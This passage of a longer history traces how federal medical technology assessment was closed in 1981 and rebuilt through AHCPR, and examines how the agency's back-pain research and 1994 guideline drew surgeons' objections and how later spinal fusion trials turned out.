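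In the fall of 1981, two health insurers, Blue Cross and Mutual of Omaha, made brief and hesitant efforts to organize support for the appropriation. They stood to gain because they could use the Center's opinions to decide what their policies should cover. But they would get the same benefit if somebody else did the lobbying, which may be why they did not try harder.

Blumenthal dates the Center's closure to October 1981, the first month of fiscal year 1982. Foote and the obituary of Perry both put it in 1982. They may mean when the Center finished winding up, or the fiscal year for which it had no money. All the accounts agree that it never received an appropriation under the renewed law.

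### Was it the lobbying?

In 1982, Perry published an explanation that stressed the role of industry and medical organizations in bringing the Center down. Blumenthal, writing a year later, agreed that the AMA had worked hard and effectively against it, but he did not think outside opposition fully explained the outcome. He also cited pressure to cut federal spending, weak support from the department's leaders, rivalry with other agencies, and the lack of organized groups that would fight for the Center in Congress. Perry's obituary gives a simpler cause, the Reagan administration's budget cuts.

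Budget cutting alone does not fully explain the Center's loss of funding. The Center was cheap, and even the lowest estimate of its savings to Medicare far exceeded its cost. The 1981 act also cut its ceiling more sharply than those of its two sister offices, measured against the 1981 ceilings that Congress had set for all three in a 1978 law. The ceiling for the National Center for Health Services Research fell 56 percent, from $45 million to $20 million, and the ceiling for the National Center for Health Statistics fell 44 percent, from $70 million to $39 million. The Center's ceiling fell 91 percent, and it then lost its appropriation altogether. This comparison is rough, and it exaggerates the difference because the Center's old ceiling had always been unrealistic. But general austerity would more likely have shrunk the Center than eliminated it.

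Lobbying explains the wording of the renewal very well. The AMA attacked the standards and HIMA attacked the list, Hatch's staff worked with both groups, and both provisions disappeared. Lobbying explains the loss of the money less well. By August the two groups had won much of what they had asked for, and HIMA had never seriously objected to what remained. Stockman had opposed the Center since 1978 and apparently needed no persuading. Lobbying also can't explain why the Center's research program was so small. Neither group had made research its main target, yet Congress had given it very little money even under President Carter, whose administration was broadly friendly.

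The AMA probably did the most damage indirectly, by making the Center notorious. Lynn Etheredge, who was in charge of health programs at OMB, told Blumenthal that this tiny office had become "a symbol of government and the future of health care regulation". The Center's success with Medicare helped make it a symbol, because it drew attention to coverage decisions that HCFA had previously made in obscurity. The administration wanted less regulation, and closing the Center was an easy way to show that.

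The symbolism still does not explain why nobody stopped it. The best explanation is that the Center had no constituency to defend it. Suppose one negative opinion saves Medicare $50 million a year, while a company loses $10 million in sales and surgeons lose the rest in fees (the figures are invented). The saving is 50 cents for each of 100 million taxpayers, too little for any of them to write to a senator, but the company and the surgeons will write. The benefits of research were even harder to see. Richmond, the assistant secretary who had supervised the Center, recalled no great pressure from any outside group, even the more liberal health organizations, to do something about medical technology. Senior officials in the department were busy with larger programs, and an office without their support had little chance of growing.

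The Food and Drug Administration had far more power over manufacturers than the Center, since it could keep a drug or device off the market, yet it survived the same administration with a reduced budget. Regulatory power was therefore not enough to get an agency closed in 1981. Foote points out that the public strongly supported federal checks on product safety, that companies had grown used to them, and that doctors found the resulting data valuable. By contrast, hardly anyone outside government knew what they would lose if the Center closed.

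The evidence better supports Blumenthal's broader account, with the hostility of Stockman's office as the immediate cause. If Carter had won the 1980 election, the Center would probably have stayed open but very small, since his own budget office had repeatedly cut its funding. This is a judgment about a single case, and neither Perry nor Blumenthal was a neutral observer. Blumenthal said, for example, that no one at the Center was to blame for the weakness of its research program.

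### Why the most threatening work came back

After the Center closed, the health department soon gave its job of advising Medicare to another office, under the same president. Schweiker had opposed this work as a senator, but his own department could not do without it. The transfer is evidence against the idea that opponents closed the Center because its Medicare advice threatened them, since they should then have made sure that nobody else took over the work.

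The Center's medical advice had become useful to people with power. HCFA still needed it, and also wanted a second office to share the blame for unpopular decisions. Senior health officials liked the prospect of lower Medicare spending and had worked hard to make the arrangement succeed. Research and published standards had no such backing, because federal officials could make their immediate decisions just as easily if the Center stopped funding studies.

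Coverage advice could also survive in a form that attracted less hostility. The new unit was smaller and less visible than the Center, with a much smaller budget and less experienced staff. Foote adds that it was less independent, worked closely with HCFA's staff to define each question, and looked only at safety and efficacy. It had no authority to set priorities among technologies. Its opinions could still cost doctors and manufacturers money, but it was harder to portray as a symbol of government control.

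The opponents' success was therefore narrower than it appeared in October 1981. They had removed a public body that might have set standards for doctors and reviewed new devices early, but Medicare could still refuse payment. The device makers had also lost something they valued because the Center, as Foote observes, had been a place where companies and doctors could argue openly about a technology.

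## How was federal assessment rebuilt by 1989, and what was AHCPR told to do?

Congress rebuilt federal assessment in two steps. In 1984 it gave legal standing to the small office that had inherited the Center's Medicare work. By 1989, researchers had persuaded Congress that Medicare was paying for a lot of care whose value nobody had established. That year Congress created AHCPR, which had nearly $100 million in its first year, about twelve times what the Center had received in total. AHCPR had to pay research teams to find out which common treatments work best, and it had to convene panels to write guidelines for doctors and patients.

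### A small office and a half-private council

The federal fact sheet *Medicare: Technology Assessment and Medical Coverage Decisions* reports that the Center's successor, the Office of Health Technology Assessment, produced between one and nine formal assessments a year, although HCFA relied on it almost exclusively for national coverage decisions. The office belonged to the Public Health Service, the part of the health department that also included NIH. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Setting Priorities for Health Technology Assessment* (1992), Congress kept the office out of HCFA to reduce any appearance of a conflict of interest, since HCFA had to pay for whatever Medicare covered.

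In his *Editorial Introduction* (1985), Perry, the Center's former director, counted at least 45 American organizations that did some kind of technology assessment. The private ones chose topics to suit their own members, most assessors ignored costs, and nobody kept a central record of the results. The National Center for Health Services Research was the only federal agency with a mandate to sponsor research on assessment, and it spent less than $4.5 million on technology assessment in fiscal 1984.

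In 1983 the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the private National Academy of Sciences, proposed moving assessment partly outside government, to a consortium that would combine public and private money. After 1981 the idea was attractive because Congress could not close such a body just by leaving it out of a spending bill. But if manufacturers and insurers paid for the consortium, they might expect to influence its findings.

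Members of Congress introduced at least five bills on the subject in 1984. The one that passed gave the Office of Health Technology Assessment a basis in law and gave its parent agency a new advisory council much like the Center's. It also allowed a grant to the Academy for a Council on Health Care Technology. The government could contribute up to $500,000 for planning if the Academy raised a third of the cost privately. After that, the Institute had to raise two dollars from insurers, manufacturers and others for each federal dollar.

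Perry doubted that private donors would keep paying on that scale. Insurers had made a feeble effort to save the Center in 1981. The council did set up panels on methods, information and evaluation, and in 1990 the Institute published its trial list of national priorities for assessment. The list helped other assessors choose topics, but someone still had to do the studies.

### Why did similar patients get different care?

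The strongest argument for paying for those studies came from John Wennberg, a physician at Dartmouth who compared how often doctors in different places used the same treatments. A British study had found such variation in the 1930s, when the share of schoolchildren whose tonsils had been removed varied more than tenfold across England and Wales.

Wennberg's best-known comparison was between Boston and New Haven, two cities with similar populations where teaching hospitals provided most of the hospital care. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Identifying Health Technologies That Work* (1994) recounts the results. In 1982 hospital care cost $889 per resident in Boston and $451 in New Haven. Wennberg and his colleagues attributed about 80 percent of Boston's extra use to higher admission rates and the rest to longer stays. But New Haven's doctors performed some procedures more often than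 Boston's did.

These figures cannot show which city was right. Boston could have saved up to $438 per resident if its doctors were admitting people who would have done as well at home. But if New Haven's doctors were turning away people who needed a hospital, the city's low spending was harming its residents. Someone had to find out what happened to the patients to decide between these explanations.

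Robert Brook, at the research institute RAND, studied whether the treatments doctors gave were appropriate for their patients. According to the Institute of Medicine's summary of this research, Americans were spending a significant amount on care that did not suit the patient and sometimes did harm.

Together, the two lines of work offered Congress an attractive way to save money. Health costs were rising much faster than general inflation, and hospitals and doctors warned that across-the-board cuts would damage care. Research might let Medicare cut only useless care. But the savings were unproven, and good evidence can also show that patients need more care. When North Carolina later followed an AHCPR guideline and tested all newborns for sickle cell disease, its costs went up.

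Medicare's managers also became interested. In 1988 William Roper, the head of HCFA, announced an Effectiveness Initiative that would use Medicare's billing records to study how treatments and their results varied across the country. That year Wennberg and others prompted the National Center for Health Services Research to start funding teams that each studied one medical condition. Those teams became the first PORTs.

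### How AHCPR got into the budget law

By the late 1980s, health services researchers had a lobby, the Association for Health Services Research, whose leaders had concluded that the existing office was part of their problem. It was inside the office of the assistant secretary for health, where it had little prestige, and its directors kept losing budget fights. This account of their reasoning comes from *Are Appropriators Actually Authorizers in Sheep's Clothing* (Ginieczki, 2010), which draws largely on two histories by the health policy scholar Bradford Gray. Ginieczki handled the agency's relations with Congress for 14 years and is sympathetic to it, but well informed about how it dealt with the people who controlled its money.

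Congressional supporters of health services research had to make the subject sound important. One lobbyist said it was as hard to sell as "a dead fish wrapped in newspaper". Staff members of three congressional committees therefore put the word "policy" in the new agency's name to convey that it would do more than research. This was risky because a lawmaker who likes studies may still object to a federal office that makes health policy.

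They then placed the agency in the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1989, beside a much more contentious overhaul of the fees that Medicare paid doctors. In a later history quoted by Ginieczki, Gray argues that the bigger fight gave the agency political cover. Gray (1992) had found that the link to physician payment nearly prevented the agency from being created. The two accounts are compatible. The fee dispute left doctors and lawmakers little attention to spare for a research agency, but it also made the agency's fate depend on a deal over fees. The Center's renewal had passed in a similar way in 1981, attached to a Medicaid measure. Passage did not prove in either case that most members of Congress cared about technology assessment.

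The act became law on December 19, 1989. It gave AHCPR its own administrator and, according to Nutting (1991) in *The Primary Care Research Program of AHCPR*, a status within the Public Health Service similar to that of NIH. The Office of Health Technology Assessment moved into the agency, which had to advise the health secretary on what federal programs should pay for.

The act, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines* (1990), also narrowed the grounds for that advice. AHCPR could consider social and ethical questions when it assessed a technology, but for its payment recommendations the act listed only safety, efficacy, effectiveness and, where appropriate, cost-effectiveness and proper use. That list would have made it hard to justify advising against payment because a treatment was "controversial", as the Center had done with transsexual surgery.

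### Three sources of money

Besides an ordinary appropriation, Congress gave AHCPR other sources of money, including a levy on other health agencies. The law already let the health secretary set aside up to 1 percent of the Public Health Service's appropriations for evaluating programs, and Congress now entitled AHCPR to an amount equal to 40 percent of that maximum. On a hypothetical $10 billion in appropriations, the maximum levy would be $100 million and AHCPR's share would be $40 million.

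NIH contributed the most because it had the largest budget. The levy thus paid for assessment with NIH's money, which the Center's supporters had twice failed to do. It also made the old grievance permanent. Ginieczki reports that groups allied with the contributing agencies saw the levy as a loss of critical funds and tried unsuccessfully to repeal it.

The other source was Medicare. Congress authorized $50 million for research on treatment outcomes in fiscal 1990, rising to $185 million in fiscal 1994. It specified that the trust funds that pay Medicare's bills should supply two-thirds of the money at first and 70 percent later, which would have come to $129.5 million for 1994. Supporters argued that the research would save Medicare more than it cost. Opponents thought it diverted scarce money from patients' care.

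Most of the Medicare money never came, because these sums too were only authorizations. *Practice Guidelines* (Jaggar, 1995), testimony to a House subcommittee by Sarah Jaggar of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, put AHCPR's budget for fiscal 1995 at $163 million. The trust funds provided $5.8 million of this and the levy $18.2 million. The remaining $139 million, or 85 percent, was an ordinary annual appropriation. AHCPR's budget was far larger than the Center's had been, but it also depended on a yearly vote in Congress.

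### What a PORT did

A Patient Outcomes Research Team studied one condition and compared all the usual ways of treating it. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Outcomes Research Teams (PORTS)* (1991) lists 11 teams funded by October 1990. Ten of them each received about $0.9 million to $1.1 million for their first year, roughly nine to eleven times the size of a typical Center project. Each team had to include academic specialists, clinicians from community practice, and experts in statistics, economics and survey research.

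The team first reviewed the published studies. This could be a large job. The cataract team estimated that more than 3,000 relevant articles on surgery had appeared in ten years, few of them reporting randomized trials. Next, the team searched insurance claims for deaths, repeat operations and other complications. Claims do not record how much pain patients have, so researchers also had to ask patients directly. The knee replacement team telephoned patients in Indiana, western Pennsylvania and Ontario every six months.

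Many teams then used decision analysis, which combines the chance of each result with the value a patient places on it. Suppose a prostate operation cures 80 of every 100 men, leaves 15 unchanged and makes 5 incontinent (the figures are invented). On a scale where 1 is perfect health, a man with troublesome symptoms rates his present life at 0.90 and life with incontinence at 0.50. The operation is worth 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.96 to him, which is more than 0.90, so he should have it. For a man with mild symptoms who rates his present life at 0.98, the same calculation gives 0.972, which is less than 0.98, so he should wait.

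Finally, the team had to turn its findings into recommendations, spread them among doctors and measure whether practice changed.

Wennberg's own team took this approach to enlarged prostates. Many surgeons had operated early because they believed it prevented worse trouble later, and the team showed that this belief was unfounded. It concluded that patients should decide according to their symptoms and their attitude to risk, and used interactive video to explain the choices. The finding also mattered to surgeons' incomes. Asch noted in *PORT Research Compared with Clinical Research*, a background paper for the Institute's study, that one prostate operation had brought in 32 percent of urologists' Medicare revenue in 1986. He warned that doctors might feel their practices were on trial, particularly because the teams concentrated on the most lucrative services.

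The method had a serious weakness because doctors and patients had chosen the treatments in the insurance records, so the groups being compared could differ from the start. A randomized trial assigns treatments by chance to make the groups alike. If surgeons operate mainly on the fitter patients, perhaps 2 percent of those patients die within a year, compared with 5 percent of the patients who did not have surgery, even if the operation does nothing. Archie Cochrane, the British epidemiologist whose 1972 book shaped this field, had argued that such studies could not reliably separate effective care from useless care.

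PORTs had reason to accept the risk. Trials were slow and expensive, and they often tested a treatment on carefully chosen patients treated by experts, so their results were a poor guide to how it would work in an ordinary hospital. But PORT researchers had to judge which studies to include and how to adjust for differences between patients, and anyone who disliked a finding could attack those judgments. One of the first four teams, led by Richard Deyo at the University of Washington, received $896,049 in 1989 to study back pain, and its conclusions later angered spine surgeons.

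### How a guideline panel worked

AHCPR's second main tool was the clinical practice guideline. The 1989 act set the rules for these guidelines. Jaggar later described those rules, as did the D.C. Circuit in *Sofamor Danek Group, Inc. v. Gaus* (1995).

1. AHCPR chose the condition after consulting HCFA. It considered how many patients a guideline could help and how much treatments and their results varied.
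2. It publicly invited nominations for the panel and consulted medical organizations, including those of general practitioners and the relevant specialists.
3. It appointed the members, usually 15 to 20 of them. The law required practicing physicians and consumers of health care. By the time of the court case, two members also had to be people who did not earn their living by treating the condition.
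4. The panel decided what the guideline would cover and reviewed the research. For early HIV care this meant assessing about 36,000 references. A review could take nine months and cost up to $235,000.
5. The panel wrote recommendations based on the "best available research and professional judgment", relying on judgment where studies were missing.
6. AHCPR published the result in versions for clinicians and for patients, distributed it and studied its effects. No official in AHCPR or the health department could alter or reject the panel's text.

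The ban on official changes was meant to keep the federal government out of medical judgment while leaving one official accountable for the process. Peter Budetti, who was closely involved in drafting the law, told the Institute of Medicine committee that guidelines "are not to be federal creations". The ban answered the AMA's old complaint about the competence of government officials. But it also prevented AHCPR's administrator from correcting or softening a passage before publication, even though the agency had chosen the topic, appointed the panel and paid for the work. The Institute of Medicine committee suspected that most people would keep saying the agency developed the guidelines.

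The guidelines also had more force than this arrangement suggests. Congress ordered AHCPR to arrange for "standards of quality, performance measures, and medical review criteria" as well as guidelines, and told the health secretary to provide for the use of the first guidelines in Medicare. AHCPR thus had a stronger version of the power over standards that the Center had lost in 1981. The law still passed with little opposition, perhaps because doctors would help write the documents and medical societies and insurers had begun writing their own guidelines.

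Congress wanted the first three guidelines by January 1, 1991, but panels took between 18 and 42 months, and the earliest guidelines appeared in March 1992. AHCPR planned to spend about $2 million on the guideline program in fiscal 1990, and by 1995 the program cost about $6 million a year, under 4 percent of the agency's budget. By then AHCPR had distributed more than 15 million copies of the guidelines. They were probably the agency's most visible work to most doctors.

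### Did the agency's success expose it to attack?

Gray and colleagues (2003), in *AHCPR and the Changing Politics of Health Services Research*, argue that the same three strategies, which they call bureaucratic, marketing and constituency building, won AHCPR its funding and later nearly got it abolished. The bureaucratic strategy fits the campaign to turn a subordinate office into a full agency, and the marketing strategy fits the new name and the promise of savings. Constituency building fits the effort to give more groups a stake in the research. All three made the research more visible and consequential, which won larger budgets but also gave more people a reason to object.

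The Office of Health Technology Assessment drew little attention and survived through the 1980s, which supports this argument. The Center's history fits less well, because it made powerful enemies despite having a tiny budget and almost no marketing. Any office whose findings affect medical incomes will probably make some enemies. The strategies of the late 1980s made more of them, but a less visible AHCPR might never have had the money to study back pain or anything else on that scale.

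The bureaucratic and constituency strategies were also sensible responses to what had gone wrong in 1981. The Center had lacked defenders, while AHCPR had university researchers across the country who depended on its grants. Congress reserved 8 of the 17 appointed seats on the agency's advisory council for researchers and made the directors of NIH and HCFA voting members. The law on the Center's council had guaranteed seats to device makers, but the new law did not. This reduced the danger of industry capture, but it also took away a formal place for manufacturers to argue their case before they went to Congress.

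## What did AHCPR's back-pain reviewers find, and how well do the surgeons' objections hold up?

AHCPR's researchers reported in 1992 that nobody had compared spinal fusion with other treatments in a randomized trial. In 1994 a separate panel advised against fusion in the first three months of back pain. Surgeons answered, correctly, that an untested operation might still work. They also said insurers would use the findings to refuse payment, which was a reasonable fear. Their charges of bias and waste were weaker. Later trials have mostly supported the researchers' doubts about fusion for ordinary chronic back pain.

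The review and the guideline came from different groups. Richard Deyo, an internist, led the back-pain PORT, which had won its grant in open competition. Stanley Bigos, an orthopedic surgeon from Deyo's university, chaired the guideline panel. AHCPR chose the panel's 23 members from more than 200 nominees. In *AHCPR Sponsors Back Pain Outcome Assessment Team*, an interview in the chiropractors' newspaper Dynamic Chiropractic, Deyo said his team was not supposed to write guidelines and that the agency was eager to keep the two projects separate. But AHCPR also put Deyo on the panel, which made the projects easy to confuse.

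### The 1992 review of fusion studies

Surgeons fuse vertebrae with bone grafts and had more than one theory of why this should relieve pain. One was that some vertebrae move too much and press on nerves. A more disputed theory was that a worn disc is itself painful and hurts less once fusion takes the load off it.

The PORT's review appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and *Meta-analysis of the results of lumbar spine fusion* (Turner, Herron and Deyo, 1993) summarized it a year later. The reviewers searched for English-language articles published from 1966 to April 1991 and asked six spine surgeons for others. They left out studies of severe deformities, birth defects and diseases that affect the whole body. To qualify, a study had to follow at least 30 adults for at least a year after fusion and describe their condition beforehand. Of 472 articles, 250 looked relevant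 and 47 qualified.

Staff then blacked out the authors, hospitals, journals and dates so that a famous surgeon's name could not sway the readers. Two investigators extracted the data separately and settled disagreements by discussion. Because rating methods differed between studies, they classed all outcomes as satisfactory (excellent, good or improved) or unsatisfactory (fair, poor or unimproved).

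Across the 47 studies, an average of 68 percent of patients had a satisfactory result after fusion, but the figure ranged from 16 to 95 percent. None of the studies was a randomized trial, and without a comparison group even the average is hard to interpret. If 40 of every 100 patients would have been satisfied without surgery, fusion helped about 28, but if 68 would have been satisfied anyway, it exposed all 100 to its risks without increasing the number satisfied.

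Study design also seemed to affect the results. In the four studies that clearly enrolled patients before treatment and followed them forward, 54 percent of patients did well, compared with 73 percent in the 18 that looked back through old cases. Looking back makes it easier to miss patients who did badly and went elsewhere. Only seven studies clearly had someone other than the operating surgeon judge the outcome, and a quarter of the studies did not report how many levels of the spine the surgeon had fused.

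Four studies compared operations with and without fusion for a herniated disc, in which material from a disc bulges out and can press on a nerve. Three found no advantage for fusion. The fourth found one, but its two groups of patients differed from the start, and only 39 percent of those without fusion did well, far fewer than in most other reports.

Complications were common. In about 14 percent of patients the bones failed to join, and almost 9 percent had lasting pain where the surgeon had taken bone for the graft. Nearly 3 percent suffered nerve damage. Metal implants failed in about 7 percent of the patients who had them. The success rate reported in studies with implants (71 percent) was close to the rate in studies without them (67 percent), which mattered to manufacturers as well as surgeons.

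Turner and colleagues did find one encouraging comparison, in patients who had both degenerative spondylolisthesis, in which a worn vertebra slips forward over the one below, and stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal that squeezes the nerves. The surgeons Harry Herkowitz and Lawrence Kurz assigned these patients alternately to laminectomy, which removes bone to relieve the pressure, or laminectomy with fusion. Results were good or excellent in 96 percent of the fusion group and 44 percent of those who had laminectomy alone. Alternation is weaker than random assignment because a surgeon can foresee which treatment the next patient will get.

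The reviewers concluded that studies had not shown when surgeons should use fusion for the disorders reviewed, and they called for randomized trials. Gray and colleagues later wrote that the PORT found no evidence to support fusion at all, a stronger claim than the reviewers made.

A separate analysis of Medicare records covered 27,111 older patients who had back surgery in 1985. The 5.6 percent who had a fusion suffered complications 1.9 times as often as the rest and were twice as likely to die within six weeks, though surgeons may have chosen fusion for patients with worse spines.

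### The 1994 guideline

The panel published its guideline on December 8, 1994, after a court refused a last-minute request to block it. AHCPR's *Acute Lower Back Problems in Adults* (1994) covered adults whose back symptoms had limited their activities for less than three months. It excluded children, chronic pain, and the treatment of fractures, tumors and infections. The panel left out chronic pain although patients disabled by chronic back problems, fewer than 5 percent of all back patients, accounted for up to 60 percent of the cost to society.

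The panel's staff screened 10,317 abstracts and obtained 3,918 full articles. For treatments, the panel accepted randomized trials that measured things patients care about, such as pain and the ability to work, as the proper test of whether something works. It then graded the support for each statement:

- A: several relevant, high-quality studies
- B: one relevant, high-quality study or several adequate ones
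- C: at least one adequate study of patients with low back pain
- D: the panel's own reading of information that did not meet its standards

The panel's central message was that most people get better on their own, with up to 90 percent recovering from their limitations within a month. It advised doctors to look first for "red flags", signs of something dangerous such as cancer, infection or a fracture. Without them, X-rays and scans are seldom useful in the first four weeks, partly because scans often show abnormal discs in people who have no pain. The panel recommended ordinary painkillers, light exercise such as walking, and a quick return to normal activities. More than four days in bed could do harm. Spinal manipulation could help in the first month for patients without signs of nerve damage, but should stop if they had not improved by then.

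The panel set out its evidence on operations in a chapter usually cited as Bigos, Bowyer and Braen (1994), *Acute Low Back Problems in Adults*. It supported removing part of a herniated disc in selected patients with severe, disabling sciatica (pain running down the leg) and clear signs of nerve compression, and gave that recommendation a B. The best evidence was a Norwegian trial that randomly assigned 126 such patients to surgery or continued conservative care. After one year, 90 percent of the surgical group and 61 percent of the others had good or fair results. Surgery brought faster relief, but the gap had nearly closed after four years, when the figures were 89 and 86 percent.

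The panel advised against fusion in the first three months of symptoms unless the patient had a fracture, a dislocation, or complications of a tumor or infection. It also recommended that surgeons consider fusion after a laminectomy where degenerative spondylolisthesis had made a vertebra move too much. The panel gave both statements a C.

The C grade for the advice against early fusion was generous. Only three of 129 articles on the subject met the panel's criteria, and none compared fusion with no fusion in patients whose pain was recent. Two made that comparison in people with chronic symptoms, and the third tested metal rods in patients who all had fusions. The advice was still sensible, since most patients recover without surgery and fusion is expensive and risky. But it was based mainly on that reasoning, not on trials in acute patients.

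It also ruled out very few operations. The panel noted that surgeons seldom considered fusion for adults in the first three months except after a fracture or dislocation. The dispute was about chronic pain, which the guideline officially did not cover. But the panel gave its critics grounds to object when it explained its advice by writing that there was "no good evidence" that fusion patients return to their former level of function, a remark that applied just as much to chronic cases.

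### The complaint about methods

NASS formed a committee to respond to the work. In a 1994 letter in the journal *Spine*, the committee criticized the literature review's methods, warned that payers or regulators might use the review's conclusions to limit fusions, and accused AHCPR of wasting taxpayers' money. Gray and colleagues describe the letter in a passage reprinted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*.

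Critics had good grounds to question the review's methods. Turner and colleagues averaged studies of different conditions and different operations, some of them decades old, so their 68 percent success rate does not describe any particular patient. Few studies of the newer implants of the late 1980s had been published by April 1991. In 25 of the 47 studies, the reviewers could not tell whether the research had been planned in advance, so the gap between 54 and 73 percent came from fewer than half of the studies.

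These faults limit what the review can show about how well fusion worked, but they do little to weaken its main conclusion. The reviewers themselves warned that their average might be too high. None of the 47 studies was a randomized trial, and a better method of combining them would not have changed that. A critic could refute the claim that such trials were missing by citing a single one.

The surgeons had a better argument about what the lack of trials meant. At the guideline's launch, a spokesman for the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons said that when a treatment is unproven, "it does not mean it is not effective or appropriate". A neurosurgeons' representative thought the panel had "overstepped" on surgery, even though his association announced its support. MPA Media, which covers chiropractic news, reported both sets of remarks.

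The academy's spokesman was right about the logic. A large trial in which two groups do equally well is evidence that a treatment adds little, but a lack of studies isn't evidence either way. The panel's wording blurred this difference, because it recommended against a treatment either if the evidence showed a lack of benefit or if the likely harms and costs outweighed the likely benefits. A reader who saw only "not recommended" could not tell which reason applied.

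Several of the panel's other verdicts later showed the danger. The panel found no evidence of benefit from heat or massage applied by a therapist, and rejected acupuncture. American guidance from 2017 recommended all three for recent back pain, citing moderate-quality evidence for heat and low-quality evidence for the others. Acetaminophen, one of the panel's preferred painkillers, did no better than a placebo in a 2014 Australian trial of about 1,650 patients.

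But the surgeons' point does not settle what to do while the evidence is missing. Heat costs almost nothing and rarely hurts anyone, so a patient can reasonably try it. An operation that damages nerves in about 3 percent of patients needs much stronger evidence. Polly, in *CMS query into the efficacy of spinal surgery*, written for fellow spine surgeons in about 2004, replied that nobody had run a randomized trial of hip or knee replacement against non-surgical care either, and no one proposed to stop paying for those. The comparison exposes a double standard, but it is imperfect because doctors can usually see a ruined hip on an X-ray and know that it is causing the pain. According to the panel, even a thorough investigation yields a definite diagnosis in only about 15 percent of people with back problems.

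### The fear of payers and the charge of waste

The surgeons had good reason to expect payers to use the research, because its sponsors and authors said so. Deyo told Dynamic Chiropractic that if some services proved ineffective, "third-party payers will prefer not to be paying for them". In AHCPR's press release for the guideline, *Most Acute Low Back Problems Go Away; Only Some Treatments Beneficial* (1994), the agency's administrator suggested that the country might save up to a third of what it spent treating acute back problems.

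In the same release, the panel estimated that surgery helps only about one in 100 people with acute low back problems. Of 1,000 such people, roughly 900 recover within a month. If the ten whom surgery helps are all among the other 100, it helps one in ten of those who haven't recovered by then. Surgeons see mostly those people, so an insurer would be wrong to apply the one-in-100 figure to surgeons' patients.

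Payers eventually acted on evidence about fusion. Polly warned that private insurers almost always followed Medicare's coverage decisions, although most people who had fusions for back pain were too young for Medicare. CMS later put fusion for worn discs before its expert advisory committee, and a draft assessment prepared for CMS examined the operation in patients aged 65 and over.

Washington State Health Care Authority (2007) assessed fusion for chronic back pain, and in 2015 the state's coverage committee proposed to stop paying for it for patients with "uncomplicated" disc degeneration. The American Association of Neurological Surgeons objected in a letter (AANS, 2015) that pain that has resisted other treatment is not uncomplicated, and that most of the committee's members were far removed from caring for such patients. The committee adopted the exclusion in 2016.

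So the prediction came true in one state, but more than 20 years later and after several randomized trials. Whether that was misuse depends on what the trials found. A payer who had refused every fusion in 1992 because of the PORT's review would have misread the review.

The charge of waste is the weakest. The PORT's first-year grant was less than five cents for every $1,000 Americans spent on direct medical care for back problems in 1990. A fairer criticism is that AHCPR might have put the money toward a randomized trial instead of rereading weak studies. But a trial costs far more than a review, and its designers need to know what earlier research has settled.

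### Was the panel biased?

Critics also accused the panel of prejudice against surgery, and they could point to its membership. Deyo sat on the panel while running the PORT, and the panel used his team's reviews as evidence. Another member, the orthopedic surgeon Robert Keller, came from the Maine Medical Assessment Foundation, one of the PORT's partners. Two members were chiropractors, and the panel endorsed manipulation, which chiropractors sell. AHCPR could have avoided much of the suspicion by asking Deyo to testify to the panel instead of joining it.

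But the panel was not stacked with opponents of surgery. Six of its 23 members were surgeons (three orthopedic and three neurosurgical), including the chairman. One of the chiropractors, Scott Haldeman, was also a neurologist and a past president of NASS, according to the members' biographies reproduced in IQB's *Dolor de espalda*. More than 100 outside experts reviewed the drafts. The 1992 review also had an author from a spine institute, Larry Herron.

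The PORT also published results that favored surgeons. It sponsored a study, led by surgeons in private practice, that surveyed 281 adults in Washington State before back surgery and a year later. Sixty-five percent reported much better functioning. The study had no comparison group, which was also the main weakness of the research the PORT had criticized. Still, a team determined to discredit surgery would probably not have sponsored it.

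Deyo did not always answer the surgeons' arguments. In Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Low Back Guideline is Obsolete, Says Richard Deyo, MD*, he instead described NASS as a group of orthopedic surgeons, many of whom practiced an especially aggressive kind of surgery. That may explain why they were angry. He defended the guideline as a "reasonable model" for doctors, provided nobody pretended it covered every situation. He also conceded that it was out of date within 18 months, because slow editing had kept the panel from considering anything published after 1993.

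### What the randomized trials found about chronic pain

The trials that Turner and colleagues had asked for began to appear about a decade later. The Swedish Lumbar Spine Study Group published the first large one in 2001. It randomly assigned 294 patients with severe, long-standing back pain to one of three kinds of fusion or to ordinary non-surgical care, mainly physical therapy. After two years, pain had fallen by 33 percent in the surgical group and 7 percent in the non-surgical group.

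This result supported the surgeons, and Polly cited it as evidence that fusion works, though he acknowledged that metal screws had added no significant benefit. The trial's weakness was its comparison group. Most of these patients had already tried physical therapy without success, so the trial was partly testing whether a new treatment works better than more of the old one. Patients also knew whether they had had an operation, which can affect how much pain they report.

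A British trial compared fusion with a more demanding alternative, intensive rehabilitation. According to *Spinal Fusion for Chronic Low Back Pain*, a 2016 review, Jeremy Fairbank and colleagues recruited 349 patients aged 18 to 55 who had been in pain for at least a year and whom a surgeon considered candidates for fusion. They assigned 176 to surgery and 173 to rehabilitation, about 75 hours of exercise and education that also addressed patients' fear of movement. The main measure was a disability score from 0 (none) to 100 (bedridden).

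Over two years, the average score fell from 46.5 to 34.0 after surgery and from 44.8 to 36.1 after rehabilitation. Adjusted for the different starting scores, the improvement was about 4 points greater with surgery. Researchers often take 10 points as the smallest change a patient would notice. More than a fifth of the rehabilitation group had surgery during the trial, which probably reduced the difference between the groups. A smaller Norwegian trial, with 64 patients, also found no clear difference between fusion and a program of exercise and counseling.

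*Systematic review of randomized trials comparing lumbar fusion surgery to nonoperative care* (2007) identified five trials. It concluded that fusion may work better than unstructured nonsurgical care but perhaps no better than a structured program based on cognitive behavioral therapy, and that the trials were too flawed to support firm conclusions. Deyo was one of its two authors, so a skeptical surgeon might want to see a review by someone else.

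The surgeons' own societies published a set of guidelines that opens with *Introduction and methodology* (2014). They found that fusion and comprehensive rehabilitation had produced comparable results for patients with one or two worn discs and no stenosis or slipped vertebra. They still recommended fusion when other care had failed, and pointed out that many patients have no access to such rehabilitation. Britain's guideline body, NICE, reviewed much the same evidence and in 2016 advised doctors not to offer fusion for low back pain outside a randomized trial.

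By then the two sides disagreed less about the facts than about what a doctor should do for someone who is still in pain and cannot get the better non-surgical treatment. Fusion appears to help some of these patients, but the trials give little reason to think it helps them more than a good rehabilitation program would, and it carries the risks of surgery.

### Where surgery has proved useful

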